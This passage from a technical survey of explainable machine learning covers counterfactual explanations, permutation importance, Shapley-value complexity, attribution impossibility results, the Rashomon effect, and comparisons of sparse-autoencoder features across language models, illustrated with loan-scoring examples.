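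These experiments support the claim that greedy searches miss interactions, but they don't directly test the objection about sparse data, because the greedy search also drew fresh inputs from the whole space. Koriche and Bounia also set ε to 0.35, which made the guarantee very loose. On a set of German-style credit records, the best three features had an error of 0.247, and an explanation with no features can't have an error above 0.5. Any set would therefore have satisfied the guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't explain the method's good results. Reducing ε to 0.035 would take about 10,000 times as many queries.

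The credit explanation tests the applicant's current account, the length of the loan and her savings. Two applicants with the same results on all three tests get the same prediction about 75 per cent of the time. For a network trained on COMPAS data, the three tests were whether a person is over 31, has more than two prior offences and is under 25. Drawing these features independently produces people who are both over 31 and under 25, so the measured v partly describes how the network treats impossible cases. Koriche and Bounia acknowledge that their method ignores dependencies between features, and leave this problem to future work.

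### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected applicant may care more about what would have changed the decision than about what determined it. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, list nine properties one might want in a method for finding such changes, and prove that seven combinations of these properties are impossible.

Two of these combinations concern scope. If a method must always return a non-empty explanation and, like a global method, give the same explanations to everyone with the same decision, it can't also restrict its explanations to values that the applicant has, or to values that she lacks. The loan model shows why. It rejects salaried applicants with a variable income and self-employed applicants with a steady one. These two groups have no value in common, so no explanation can consist of values that both have. Each of the four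 values belongs to one of the groups, so no explanation can consist of values that both lack.

Amgoud and Cooper derive five types of counterfactual explanation from their axioms. The table shows them for a salaried applicant with a variable income, whose score of −1 means rejection.

| Type | What it contains | Explanations for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Values that every rejected applicant has | None |
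| Local necessary | Values of hers that would reverse the decision if they changed in any way | "Salaried"; "variable income" |
| Global sufficient | Values that rule out rejection for anyone who has them | "Salaried, steady income"; "self-employed, variable income" |
| Local sufficient, sceptical | Values she lacks that rule out rejection for anyone who has them | None |
| Local sufficient, credulous | Values she lacks that would reverse her own decision if the rest stayed the same | "Steady income"; "self-employed" |

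A global sufficient reason in this sense lists values that prevent a decision, unlike the lists of features that Bassan and colleagues study. Nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce the credulous type. This type always exists and tells the applicant what to change, but it may not work for anyone else. For example, a steady income would help her but hurt a self-employed applicant whose income now varies.

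Amgoud and Cooper also study how hard these explanations are to compute for models written as logical formulas with yes-or-no features. Checking a proposed explanation is coNP-complete for both global types but takes only linear time for the local necessary and credulous types. Finding an explanation is NP-hard for all four of these types. Finding a sceptical explanation is easier, because one can reverse all of the applicant's answers and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the reversed answers are an explanation; otherwise none exists. This shortcut fails when features have more than two values, and finding a sceptical explanation is then NP-hard too. For more restricted models, such as decision trees, some explanation tasks take only polynomial time.

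## What is lost when a method sees only inputs and outputs

Model-agnostic explanations leave out the model's mechanism, often depend on unrealistic inputs, and can take many queries to compute. But methods that use a model's internals have some of the same weaknesses, so lack of access to those internals can't cause all of them.

### Two models with the same outputs

A decision tree can compute the loan score a·b by testing job type first and then income in each branch. A small neural network with two hidden units can compute it too:

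h₁ = max(0, a + b), h₂ = max(0, −a − b), score = h₁ + h₂ − 1

For the salaried applicant with a steady income, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, so the score is 1. For the two kinds of applicant whose answers don't fit together, both units are 0 and the score is −1. A method that only queries these models gets the same four outputs from each, so it must produce the same explanation for each, apart from sampling noise.

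This loss matters when the lender's developer has to change the model. Suppose the lender wants to start approving self-employed applicants with a steady income but keep rejecting salaried applicants with a variable one. In the tree, she changes one leaf. In the network, both hidden units are 0 for both groups, so no change to the formula for the score can separate them, and she has to change the hidden units. She can't learn which part to change from an explanation based on inputs and outputs.

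When two models give the same output for every input, applicants and regulators benefit from getting the same explanation for both. An applicant could fairly complain if the reasons she received depended on which model the lender had installed. Path-dependent TreeSHAP has this fault and can give different explanations for two trees that compute the same function. Access to a model's internals also doesn't guarantee insight into its mechanism, since integrated gradients are the same for any two networks that compute the same function.

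Queries can also miss part of a model's behaviour, because nobody can try every input of a large model. If a rule affects one input in a million, 20,000 random queries have a 98 per cent chance of missing it. If the model is a decision tree, someone who can read the tree could find the leaf responsible. The weights of a large neural network help less, since even checking whether a set of features is enough to determine the prediction is coNP-complete.

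### Inputs the model never met

Shuffling a feature's values to measure its permutation importance also breaks its connection to the other features. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. After shuffling, the model would have to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

The effect on the results can be large. Suppose half of a lender's past borrowers were salaried with a steady income and all repaid (+1), and the other half were self-employed with a variable income and all defaulted (−1). Each formula in the table fits the lender's records perfectly.

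| Formula | Score of a salaried applicant with a variable income | Importance of job type | Importance of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| (a + b)/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5a − 4b | +9 | 50 | 32 |

The importances range from 0 to 50 only because the formulas differ for kinds of applicant that the lender has never met. They still describe the formulas correctly. The second formula does ignore job type, and an applicant might want to know that. But a trained model's outputs for unfamiliar kinds of applicant are largely accidents of training, so the importances are of little use for understanding how the model treats actual borrowers.

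Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those five were strongly correlated (correlation parameter 0.9). With 2,000 cases, linear regression ranked the features correctly. Random forests and neural networks ranked the two correlated features above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, the three kinds of model agreed on the ranking, so the misranking required both correlated features and a flexible model.

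Hooker and Mentch trace the misleading importance scores that come from shuffling correlated features to extrapolation. A tree in a random forest predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf. When shuffling moves a case far from the data, its new leaf may contain cases that differ from it in both correlated features. The prediction can then change a lot even if the shuffled feature has no effect on the outcome. For neural networks, the problem is that predictions far from the data vary widely between training runs.

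One remedy is conditional sampling, which replaces a feature's value with one that is realistic given the case's other features. In the lender's records, everyone with a steady income is salaried, so conditional sampling never changes anyone's job type. Both features then have an importance of 0 under all four formulas, although a formula that used neither would be useless. Weaker correlations reduce importance less. By Hooker and Mentch's formulas for linear models, a feature with a linear correlation of 0.9 with another keeps 19 per cent of its ordinary permutation importance, because the other feature accounts for 81 per cent of its variance.

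Shuffling job type and income together, with each pair of answers kept intact, gives a joint importance of 2 under every formula. Hooker and Mentch recommend a similar check, in which the analyst removes or shuffles pairs of features and then retrains the model.

Another remedy is to retrain the model after changing a single feature. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high on a random forest's default importance measure but low when Hooker and Mentch shuffled its values and trained a new forest. The new ranking reflects how much temperature improves predictions beyond what the other features provide, which may differ from how much the original forest relies on it. An auditor also usually can't retrain a purchased model.

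These remedies require information about how features occur together or the ability to train new models, and reading the model's internals provides neither. The interventional version of TreeSHAP reads every branch of a tree, but it still fills in hidden features without regard to the known ones, so it evaluates unrealistic applicants. Derivatives computed at real cases avoid this problem but can miss important effects. If the score jumps at an income of 30,000 and no applicant earns between 25,000 and 35,000, the derivative is zero for every applicant.

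Plots of how a score varies with one feature need a different remedy for unrealistic cases. Suppose a model's score rises with income and ignores savings, but applicants with higher incomes tend to have more savings. Averaging the scores of real applicants with similar savings avoids unrealistic cases, but the resulting curve rises with savings. Accumulated local effects avoid this by averaging changes in the score instead. For each applicant with savings between 4,000 and 5,000, the method computes the score with savings set to 4,000 and then to 5,000, keeps income fixed, and records the difference between the two scores. It does the same in every other interval and adds up the average differences. Here they are all zero, so the curve is correctly flat.

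The method needs enough cases in each interval, and someone has to choose the intervals. Very strong correlations can still make it fail. It also does not help when a feature has only two values, such as job type, because switching a real applicant from one value to the other can produce an unrealistic one.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose a restricted design for these plots and two methods for generating more realistic replacement values. They report that their methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation. Rudin, a leading critic of explaining black boxes, is a co-author of this work on better model-agnostic measures.

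### Computing exact Shapley values

Methods that only query a model usually estimate Shapley values instead of computing them exactly. The benefit of access to the model's internals depends on the kind of model and on the definition of v(S), the expected prediction when only the features in S are known.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when features are independent, computing Shapley values is essentially as hard as computing the model's average prediction. One direction is simple because the values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average.

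The other direction requires a way to avoid going through every set. For an applicant with n yes-or-no features, let Vₖ be the sum of v(S) over all sets of k known features. Now imagine a population in which her answers are more common, so that a share p of people with the same answer becomes (p + z)/(1 + z) for some positive number z. If E(z) is the average prediction in that population, then

V₀ + V₁·z + … + Vₙ·zⁿ = (1 + z)ⁿ · E(z)

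Computing E(z) for n + 1 different values of z gives enough equations to find all the sums. Explaining one feature requires finding these sums for the other features twice, once with the feature fixed at the applicant's answer and once with it fixed at the opposite answer. The Shapley formula weights sets by size alone, so the feature's contribution depends only on the differences between the two lists of sums and on the share of people who give the same answer as the applicant.

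For example, suppose a lender requires both savings and a guarantor. Half of all applicants have savings, half have a guarantor, and the two are independent. For an applicant with both, V₀ is ¼, V₁ is ½ + ½ = 1, and V₂ is 1. The average prediction in the altered population is ((½ + z)/(1 + z))². Multiplying it by (1 + z)² gives ¼ + z + z², whose coefficients are V₀, V₁ and V₂.

To find the contribution of her savings, we first fix savings at "yes". The prediction then depends only on the guarantor, and its expected value is ½ if we don't know whether she has one and 1 if we know she does. With savings fixed at "no", it is 0 in both cases. Half of all applicants lack savings, so learning that she has them raises the expected prediction by half the difference between the "yes" and "no" values. This increase is ¼ if the guarantor is still unknown and ½ if it is known. The contribution of her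 savings is the average over the two orders in which the features can be revealed, which is ⅜.

The average is easy to compute for linear regressions and decision trees. For logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units, computing it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. So even a readable model can be hard to explain with Shapley values. For logistic regression, explaining the log-odds instead of the probability avoids the difficulty, because the log-odds are a weighted sum.

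*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) also concerns tractable cases. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues summarise this line of work in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025), reporting that Shapley values are easy to compute for certain Boolean circuits when the features are independent. In these circuits, the parts of an "and" share no features, and the alternatives of an "or" are never true at the same time.

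Marzouk and colleagues compare the interventional and conditional definitions of v(S) for several kinds of model. The last column of the table covers features generated by a hidden Markov model, a probability model that can represent dependence between features.

| Kind of model | Interventional values | Conditional values, independent features | Conditional values, hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
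| Linear regression, decision trees, and tree ensembles that add up their outputs | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | #P-hard |
| Tree ensembles that vote on a class | Hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Neural networks of the kinds studied | Hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

All these results assume full access to the model. For trees, access makes a large difference, because someone who can only query a tree would have to allow for an unexpected output at any input they haven't tried. For neural networks in general, there is no known fast way to compute exact values, even with all the weights.

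Access to a model's internals doesn't always help with trees either. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that conditional values are #P-hard to compute when v(S) comes from the distribution in a data set. They conclude that TreeSHAP can't be corrected to compute these values exactly in polynomial time.

Marzouk and colleagues also find that global Shapley values are often as easy to compute as local ones. Their global value is the average of a feature's signed local values. With the conditional definition, this average is zero for every feature of every model, because the average of v(S) over the population is the same for every set S. Computing it quickly is therefore not much of an advantage.

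Exact values also matter less if a small error is acceptable. In the loan model, the samples that IME draws for the salaried applicant with a steady income have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the typical error is about 0.13 with 100 samples and 0.013 with 10,000. A neural network with equally variable samples would have the same typical errors, however hard its exact values are to compute. But determining whether a contribution of 0.001 is positive or negative would take millions of samples. Marzouk and colleagues add that approximations such as Kernel SHAP lack formal guarantees. Plain random sampling does have statistical guarantees, but only for sampling error, not for the choice of v(S).

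### How the explanation describes the input

LIME and similar methods translate inputs into terms that people can read, often using default settings. Sokol and Flach (2024) argue in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* that these defaults can make explanations less reliable.

For tabular data, the usual default is to divide each numerical feature into intervals that contain equal numbers of cases. Suppose a lender approves everyone with an income of at least 30,000 and rejects everyone else, and income is divided into four intervals with boundaries at 20,000, 28,000 and 40,000. Applicants with incomes of 29,000 and 32,000 are then in the same interval, although the lender rejects the first and approves the second.

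The surrogate's only input is whether a case is in the same income interval as the applicant. If incomes are evenly spread between 28,000 and 40,000, the lender approves five sixths of the people in that interval. It approves one third of the people in the other three intervals combined. The surrogate therefore gives "income between 28,000 and 40,000" a weight of ⅚ − ⅓ = +0.5, which means the explanation would show the rejected applicant's income as counting in her favour.

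The weight also depends on which other cases are in the sample. If they all come from the top interval, the weight is ⅚ − 1 = −0.17, and if they all come from the bottom two, it is +0.83. Sokol and Flach warn that explanations of this kind can be manipulated.

They recommend using the model's outputs to choose the intervals, for instance with a decision tree. In this example, one split at 30,000 would separate the approved applicants from the rejected ones. Finding that split would require only more queries, so the default intervals were a poor choice rather than an unavoidable result of limited access.

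When a method removes a patch from an image, it has to fill the gap with something, because image classifiers need a value for every pixel. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes a model that gave a picture an 83 per cent probability of showing an Eskimo dog. Replacing each patch except one with its own average colour, which is LIME's default, only lowered the probability to 77 per cent. Making those patches black instead lowered it to 9 per cent. Average colours can leave outlines visible, especially when the patches are small, so the model may still recognise the dog. Black removes more information, but it can mislead if the model associates black with a particular class.

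This one picture doesn't show how often the choice of colour matters this much. Integrated gradients, which uses the network's gradients, involves a similar choice because it also needs a baseline image. Text is easier because most text classifiers accept inputs of different lengths, so one can delete a word.

### An impossibility theorem for attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine whether attributions can answer a practical question, which is how a prediction would respond to a change in one feature. A loan applicant might want to know whether saving more would raise her score. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

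- **Completeness:** the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline cases.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose two models each compute a score from savings alone. In the first, the score rises steadily from 0 at no savings to 1 at 5,000 and keeps rising. In the second, it rises from 0 at no savings to 2 at 3,000, then falls, passing through 1 at 5,000. In both models, an applicant with savings of 5,000 scores 1 point more than someone with none, so a complete method must give her savings a contribution of 1. But saving more would raise her score in the first model and lower it in the second. If the baseline is the whole population, as it usually is for Shapley values,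 one can still make the contributions equal by adjusting the scores of people whose savings are far from hers.

The theorem generalises this example. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether a model's score rises or falls near a case. If their rule is right at least 90 per cent of the time for every model whose score rises, it is right at most 10 per cent of the time for some model whose score falls. In general, the two worst-case success rates can't add up to more than 100 per cent, a total that flipping a coin also achieves.

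The theorem assumes a continuous feature, a baseline that includes cases outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a flexible class of models, which many neural networks provide. Linear models are not flexible enough for the theorem to apply, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them. Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem showed that an explanation must fail in some neighbourhood, but this one shows that attributions can fail in the neighbourhood the applicant asks about.

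The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead people in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for simple models of the form a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random. Under their assumptions, the sign of the contribution points in the wrong direction between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

They criticise a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. A trial either applies a criterion or doesn't, so the theorem for continuous features may not cover this case, but the inference is unsafe anyway. If we compare the salaried applicant, who has a steady income, to a self-employed one whose income varies, employment type and income stability both have a Shapley value of 0, although changing either one alone would lower the salaried applicant's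 score by 2.

### Testing attributions on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested ordinary trained networks on five tabular and three image data sets. For each data set, they trained ten networks and explained the networks' predictions for 20 cases. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each case, varying one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and recorded the network's outputs. From these they checked whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

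SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though they also failed in many cases. All the methods were close to random guessing on the image data.

These results suggest that limited access didn't cause the failures. Integrated gradients use the network's internals and did about as badly as SHAP, which Bilodeau and colleagues computed from queries. LIME, which also needs only queries, sometimes did better than both. A more likely reason is that SHAP and integrated gradients compare a case with a baseline that may be far away, while the test concerned small changes. The poor results don't show that the contributions were wrong as comparisons with the baseline, but people who read a positive contribution as advice to raise that feature would often be misled.

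Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question first and then querying the model directly, which requires no access to its internals. To find out whether a watermark affects a prediction, one can vary its pixels and see whether the output changes. In their example, the watermark has ten pixels and the output can't change faster than the pixels do. When the pixels change by 5 per cent, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect an output change of more than 1 per cent over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. For a single pixel, a dozen queries would be enough. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this method works best for narrow questions.

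### Tests on models with known workings

Another way to check an attribution is to explain a model that people can already read. LIME did well in its creators' test of this kind, but a broader comparison produced mixed results for both LIME and SHAP. The comparison used 14 tabular datasets and 35 models (decision trees, linear and logistic regressions, and naive Bayes classifiers). The researchers defined the important features as those on the path to the prediction for a tree, and those with the largest weights for a regression. They averaged five explanations of each prediction and measured precision (the share of highlighted features that were important) and recall (the share of important features that were highlighted).

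Both methods generally had high precision but lower recall, so the features they highlighted usually mattered, but they missed others that also did. Their rankings of all the features agreed only weakly or moderately with the models' own rankings. LIME did best on linear regression, with perfect precision and recall on three of the seven data sets. Its precision fell below 0.5 on two others, which had only continuous features. It generally did poorly on naive Bayes classifiers, probably because it fitted a weighted sum to relationships that weren't linear.

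SHAP had very high precision on decision trees but did poorly on linear and logistic regressions. The version used for both kinds of regression has access to the model's weights, so limited access can't explain the poor results. It multiplies a feature's weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average. A feature with a weight of 10 gets a contribution of 0 if the applicant's value is average, while one with a weight of 1 gets a contribution of 2 if her value is two units above average. The test counted the first feature as more important because its weight is larger. SHAP ranked the second one higher because that feature accounts for more of the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. Both rankings describe the model correctly, so SHAP's poor results are partly due to the test using a different measure of importance.

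## Does an explanation carry over from one model to another?

Anyone can run a method that works on any model on a new one, but the explanation describes only that new model. Lenders retrain their models regularly, and scientists often want to learn about a disease rather than about one network, so both need to know which findings would still hold for a different model.

### The Rashomon effect and model class reliance

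Under the Rashomon effect, models that predict about equally well can rely on different features. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much they can differ. They start with a model class F and a reference model f_ref, such as the one a lender already uses. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose average loss is at most ε above that of the reference:

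R(ε) = { f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(f_ref) + ε }

They measure a model's reliance on a feature with a version of permutation importance, written as a ratio:

MR(f) = (loss of f after shuffling the feature) / (loss of f on the original data)

A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest MR(f) in the Rashomon set.

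Suppose a lender predicts how much borrowers will repay from two records of their income, one from the employer and one from the tax office. The two records always match. Repayment equals income plus random noise, and income and noise each have a variance of 1. A model gives the employer's record a weight w between 0 and 1 and the tax record the weight 1 − w. Every choice of w gives the same predictions, with a mean squared error of 1. Shuffling the employer's record replaces a borrower's income x in that record with another borrower's income x′. The error becomes w·(x − x′) plus noise, and its mean square is 1 + 2w².

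| Weight of employer's record | Weight of tax record | Error | Error after shuffling employer's record | Reliance on employer's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The range is therefore 1 to 3, even when no extra error is allowed. The range also depends on which models the class includes. If negative weights are allowed, weights of 2 and −1 predict just as well and give a reliance of 9, and larger weights raise the reliance without limit.

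Shuffling both records together gives a reliance of 3 for every model whose weights add up to 1. So only the finding that a model relies on income, not on the employer's record in particular, carries over to the others. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version of reliance, which is 1 here for every model because the employer's record contains nothing that the tax record lacks.

If the lower end of the range of reliance on a feature is high, every accurate model in the class must rely on that feature. If the upper end is low, developers can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy. Fisher and colleagues describe computing the range for neural networks as an open problem.

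They applied the idea to COMPAS, whose workings are secret. They measured how much a model could rely on race and sex while still predicting COMPAS scores fairly accurately. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them are probably not the main factors in the score. They assumed that at least one accurate model in their class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. This is a weaker assumption than ProPublica's linear model required, but nobody can check it without access to COMPAS.

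### What agreement between models shows

People usually compare a few models rather than a whole Rashomon set. If the explanations agree, the agreement may be due to a fact about the data. In the income example, every accurate model has to use at least one of the two records, because nothing else predicts repayment.

Agreement can also come from a shared error. Ten classifiers trained on the newsgroup posts described earlier might all rely on the word "Posting", and all ten would then do badly on ordinary websites. Their agreement would reflect a pattern in the training data rather than anything about atheism.

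Shared training choices can also make models' explanations agree more. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares the attributions of networks that perform almost equally well. Networks with different starting weights agreed less on the most relevant features than networks that differed only in the order of the training data or in dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Researchers who reuse the same starting weights may therefore overestimate how well a finding carries over to other models.

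Disagreement between two models' explanations doesn't show that either explanation is wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites work in which the same feature had attributions of opposite sign in models with nearly identical accuracy. It also cites evidence that advice based on one model's decisions can be invalid for an equally good model. An applicant who follows a lender's advice could therefore be rejected again after the lender retrains its model.

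Differences between explanations can even be useful, because they can reveal differences between models that don't yet show in their behaviour. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) studied policies, which are models that choose a series of actions. Some policies behaved identically at first but had different attributions, and their behaviour diverged once conditions changed.

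### Testing explanations on a second model

Some researchers use a second model, trained on the same data, to evaluate explanations of the first. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, lists several ways to do this. The simplest is to explain the same input for both models and measure how similar the explanations are. Another is to change the features that mattered to the first model and see whether the second model's prediction changes. For counterfactual explanations, researchers can check whether the suggested change reverses both models' predictions.

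DFKI warns that high or low agreement doesn't always reflect the quality of an explanation, because different models may learn different but valid rules. For example, the lender's past borrowers were either salaried with steady incomes or self-employed with variable ones, so formulas a and b both fit its records perfectly. "Job type" correctly explains formula a, but changing job type has no effect on formula b, so the explanation would fail the test.

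These tests make more sense for advice than for descriptions. One version that DFKI lists counts how many counterfactuals remain valid for all copies of a model whose weights have been changed slightly. An applicant has good reason to care whether her counterfactual remains valid, because she may reapply after the model has changed. But small changes to the weights may not represent full retraining, which can produce a very different model.

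Whether two models' explanations appear to agree also depends on how agreement is measured. According to *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), some common scores rate the same explanation highly for models that weigh their features differently. If a score uses only the signs and order of the feature weights, it doesn't distinguish weights of 0.5 and 0.3 from weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so two models can appear to agree even though one relies far more on its first feature.

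### Methods that disagree about one model

Comparisons between models are harder to interpret when explanation methods disagree about a single model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often run into these disagreements. The interviewees cared mostly about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. They generally didn't compare the features' numerical scores, because the methods use different scales.

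Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for several predictions. For a network that classifies news articles, most pairs agreed on which word belonged in a given position for fewer than 10 per cent of the top 11 positions. Random rankings would agree about 2 per cent of the time, since each text has about 44 words.

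Some of the higher scores are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. On the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features, so any two lists must share at least three, and random lists share 71 per cent of their features on average. The results for images also varied with the units of explanation. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which ranked patches of pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

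Disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural networks than for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may be harder to explain accurately, so different methods make different mistakes. But the methods also measure different things. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did integrated gradients and gradients multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. The second also takes into account the feature's value or its distance from a baseline. Much of the disagreement could therefore remain even if every method worked perfectly.

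The choice of method can also decide whether two models appear to agree. In the example of two savings models that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem generalises, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give savings the same contribution in both models, while plain gradients give it opposite signs. A comparison should therefore use the same method for both models, chosen to suit the question.

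Few practitioners seem to have a principled rule for choosing between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed people such explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86 per cent of responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would make conflicts rarer, but agreement produced by training is weak evidence that the explanations are right.

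### Features and circuits inside networks

All these comparisons concern a model's input features. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead ask whether networks have similar internal parts, which attributions based on inputs and outputs can't show. As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). In this field, a feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a punctuation mark. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task.

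Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, and so on. It approximates each list of activations x as

x ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ, with fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

up to a constant. Training keeps most of the fᵢ at zero, so only a few features are active for any token.

Individual neurons rarely match between networks. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites a study of GPT-2 models with different starting weights, in which only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts across models. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which may hide features that the models share.

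### Transformers and recurrent networks

Most research on the internals of language models has focused on transformers, which access earlier tokens directly. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent networks, which update a running summary of the text. In 2024, researchers began to test whether tools developed for transformers also work on these networks. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tests techniques for steering a model's behaviour and for reading its provisional predictions from middle layers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, found initial evidence that circuit-finding tools work on Mamba too. These results show that the methods can work on both kinds of network, but not that the networks contain the same features or circuits.

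In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a small transformer, and on a Mamba model of similar size to compare the two models' features. They then ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, recorded its highest correlation with any Mamba feature.

| Comparison with Pythia's features | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
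| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Another Pythia model, trained from a different random seed | 0.76 |
| A second set of dictionaries for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by only 0.02 compared with retraining the same architecture. Without these baselines, a reader might have attributed the whole gap between 0.74 and 1 to architecture. The comparison slightly favours Mamba because it has twice as many layers, and so twice as many candidates for each match.

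The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token. Both models also used the same tokenizer and training data, so some of the similarity may come from the text rather than how the networks process it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionaries capture only some of each model's features, and that rarer ones may differ more.

Wang and colleagues also compared circuits for induction, the task of continuing a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, the model should predict B when A appears again. In a transformer, one part records which token came before B, and another uses this record to find B when A returns. Wang and colleagues replaced selected activations in Mamba with those from an altered text and observed how the prediction changed. They found that Mamba combines A and B in a similar way but stores the result one token later. They consider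 this the same algorithm, though they compared the two circuits by inspection rather than with a numerical measure.

A later comparison is less favourable. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.78 between the activations of Mamba and a transformer, but a functional similarity of only 0.23, with 5 per cent of features transferable. Attributing this gap to architecture would require the same measurements on two transformers that differ only in their random seed.

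### One dictionary for several models

Even two dictionaries for the same model can differ greatly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B and changed only the random seed. The autoencoders shared 30 per cent of their features. A 30 per cent overlap between the dictionaries of two different models could therefore come from the random seed rather than from differences between the models.

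Training one dictionary for several models avoids having to match separate ones afterwards. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for three vision models, then compares the result with dictionaries trained for each model alone. Most of the shared dictionary's concepts had no reasonably close match (a cosine similarity above 0.5) in the separate dictionaries. The proportion with a match was 38 per cent for one model and 23 and 26 per cent for the other two, well above the proportions for random directions.

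Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four language models from different developers, each with around a billion parameters. Each model had its own encoder to turn activations into feature values and its own decoder to turn them back. During training, each model's feature values also had to reconstruct the other models' activations. The shared dictionary explained 96.6 per cent as much of the variation in the activations as separate dictionaries did. Its feature values were 1.8 times as strongly correlated between models as those from separate dictionaries whose features were matched after training.

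These figures partly reflect the training, which rewards agreement. A stricter test was to freeze the dictionary and train only a new encoder and decoder for each new model. One of these models, Qwen3.5-2B, uses a different form of attention in three quarters of its blocks. For this model, the frozen dictionary explained 97 per cent as much variation as the model's own dictionary. This is good evidence that the dictionary isn't limited to the original models, although the new encoder still learned from the features that those models had selected.

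The evidence on whether a feature's meaning carries over is narrower. Ognev and colleagues gave each feature one description and scored how clearly it fitted. Only 17 per cent of features had a description that scored 0.9 or more out of 1 in at least one of the four models. Those descriptions averaged 0.85 across all four, so good descriptions mostly carried over, but the other 83 per cent of features had no description good enough to test.

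The features' effects carried over less well than their descriptions. Steering the same feature pushed all the models towards the same concept, but scores for the features' effects on output correlated at only 0.48 between models. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the computations remain partly specific to each model. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier shared dictionaries give a concept the same index in each model but still represent it separately.

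### Crosscoders and the bias towards shared features

A crosscoder also learns one set of features for two models, but researchers often use it to find differences between them. Each feature has a direction dA in model A and a direction dB in model B. The ratio of their lengths, |dA| / (|dA| + |dB|), is near 1 for a feature found only in A and near ½ for a shared one.

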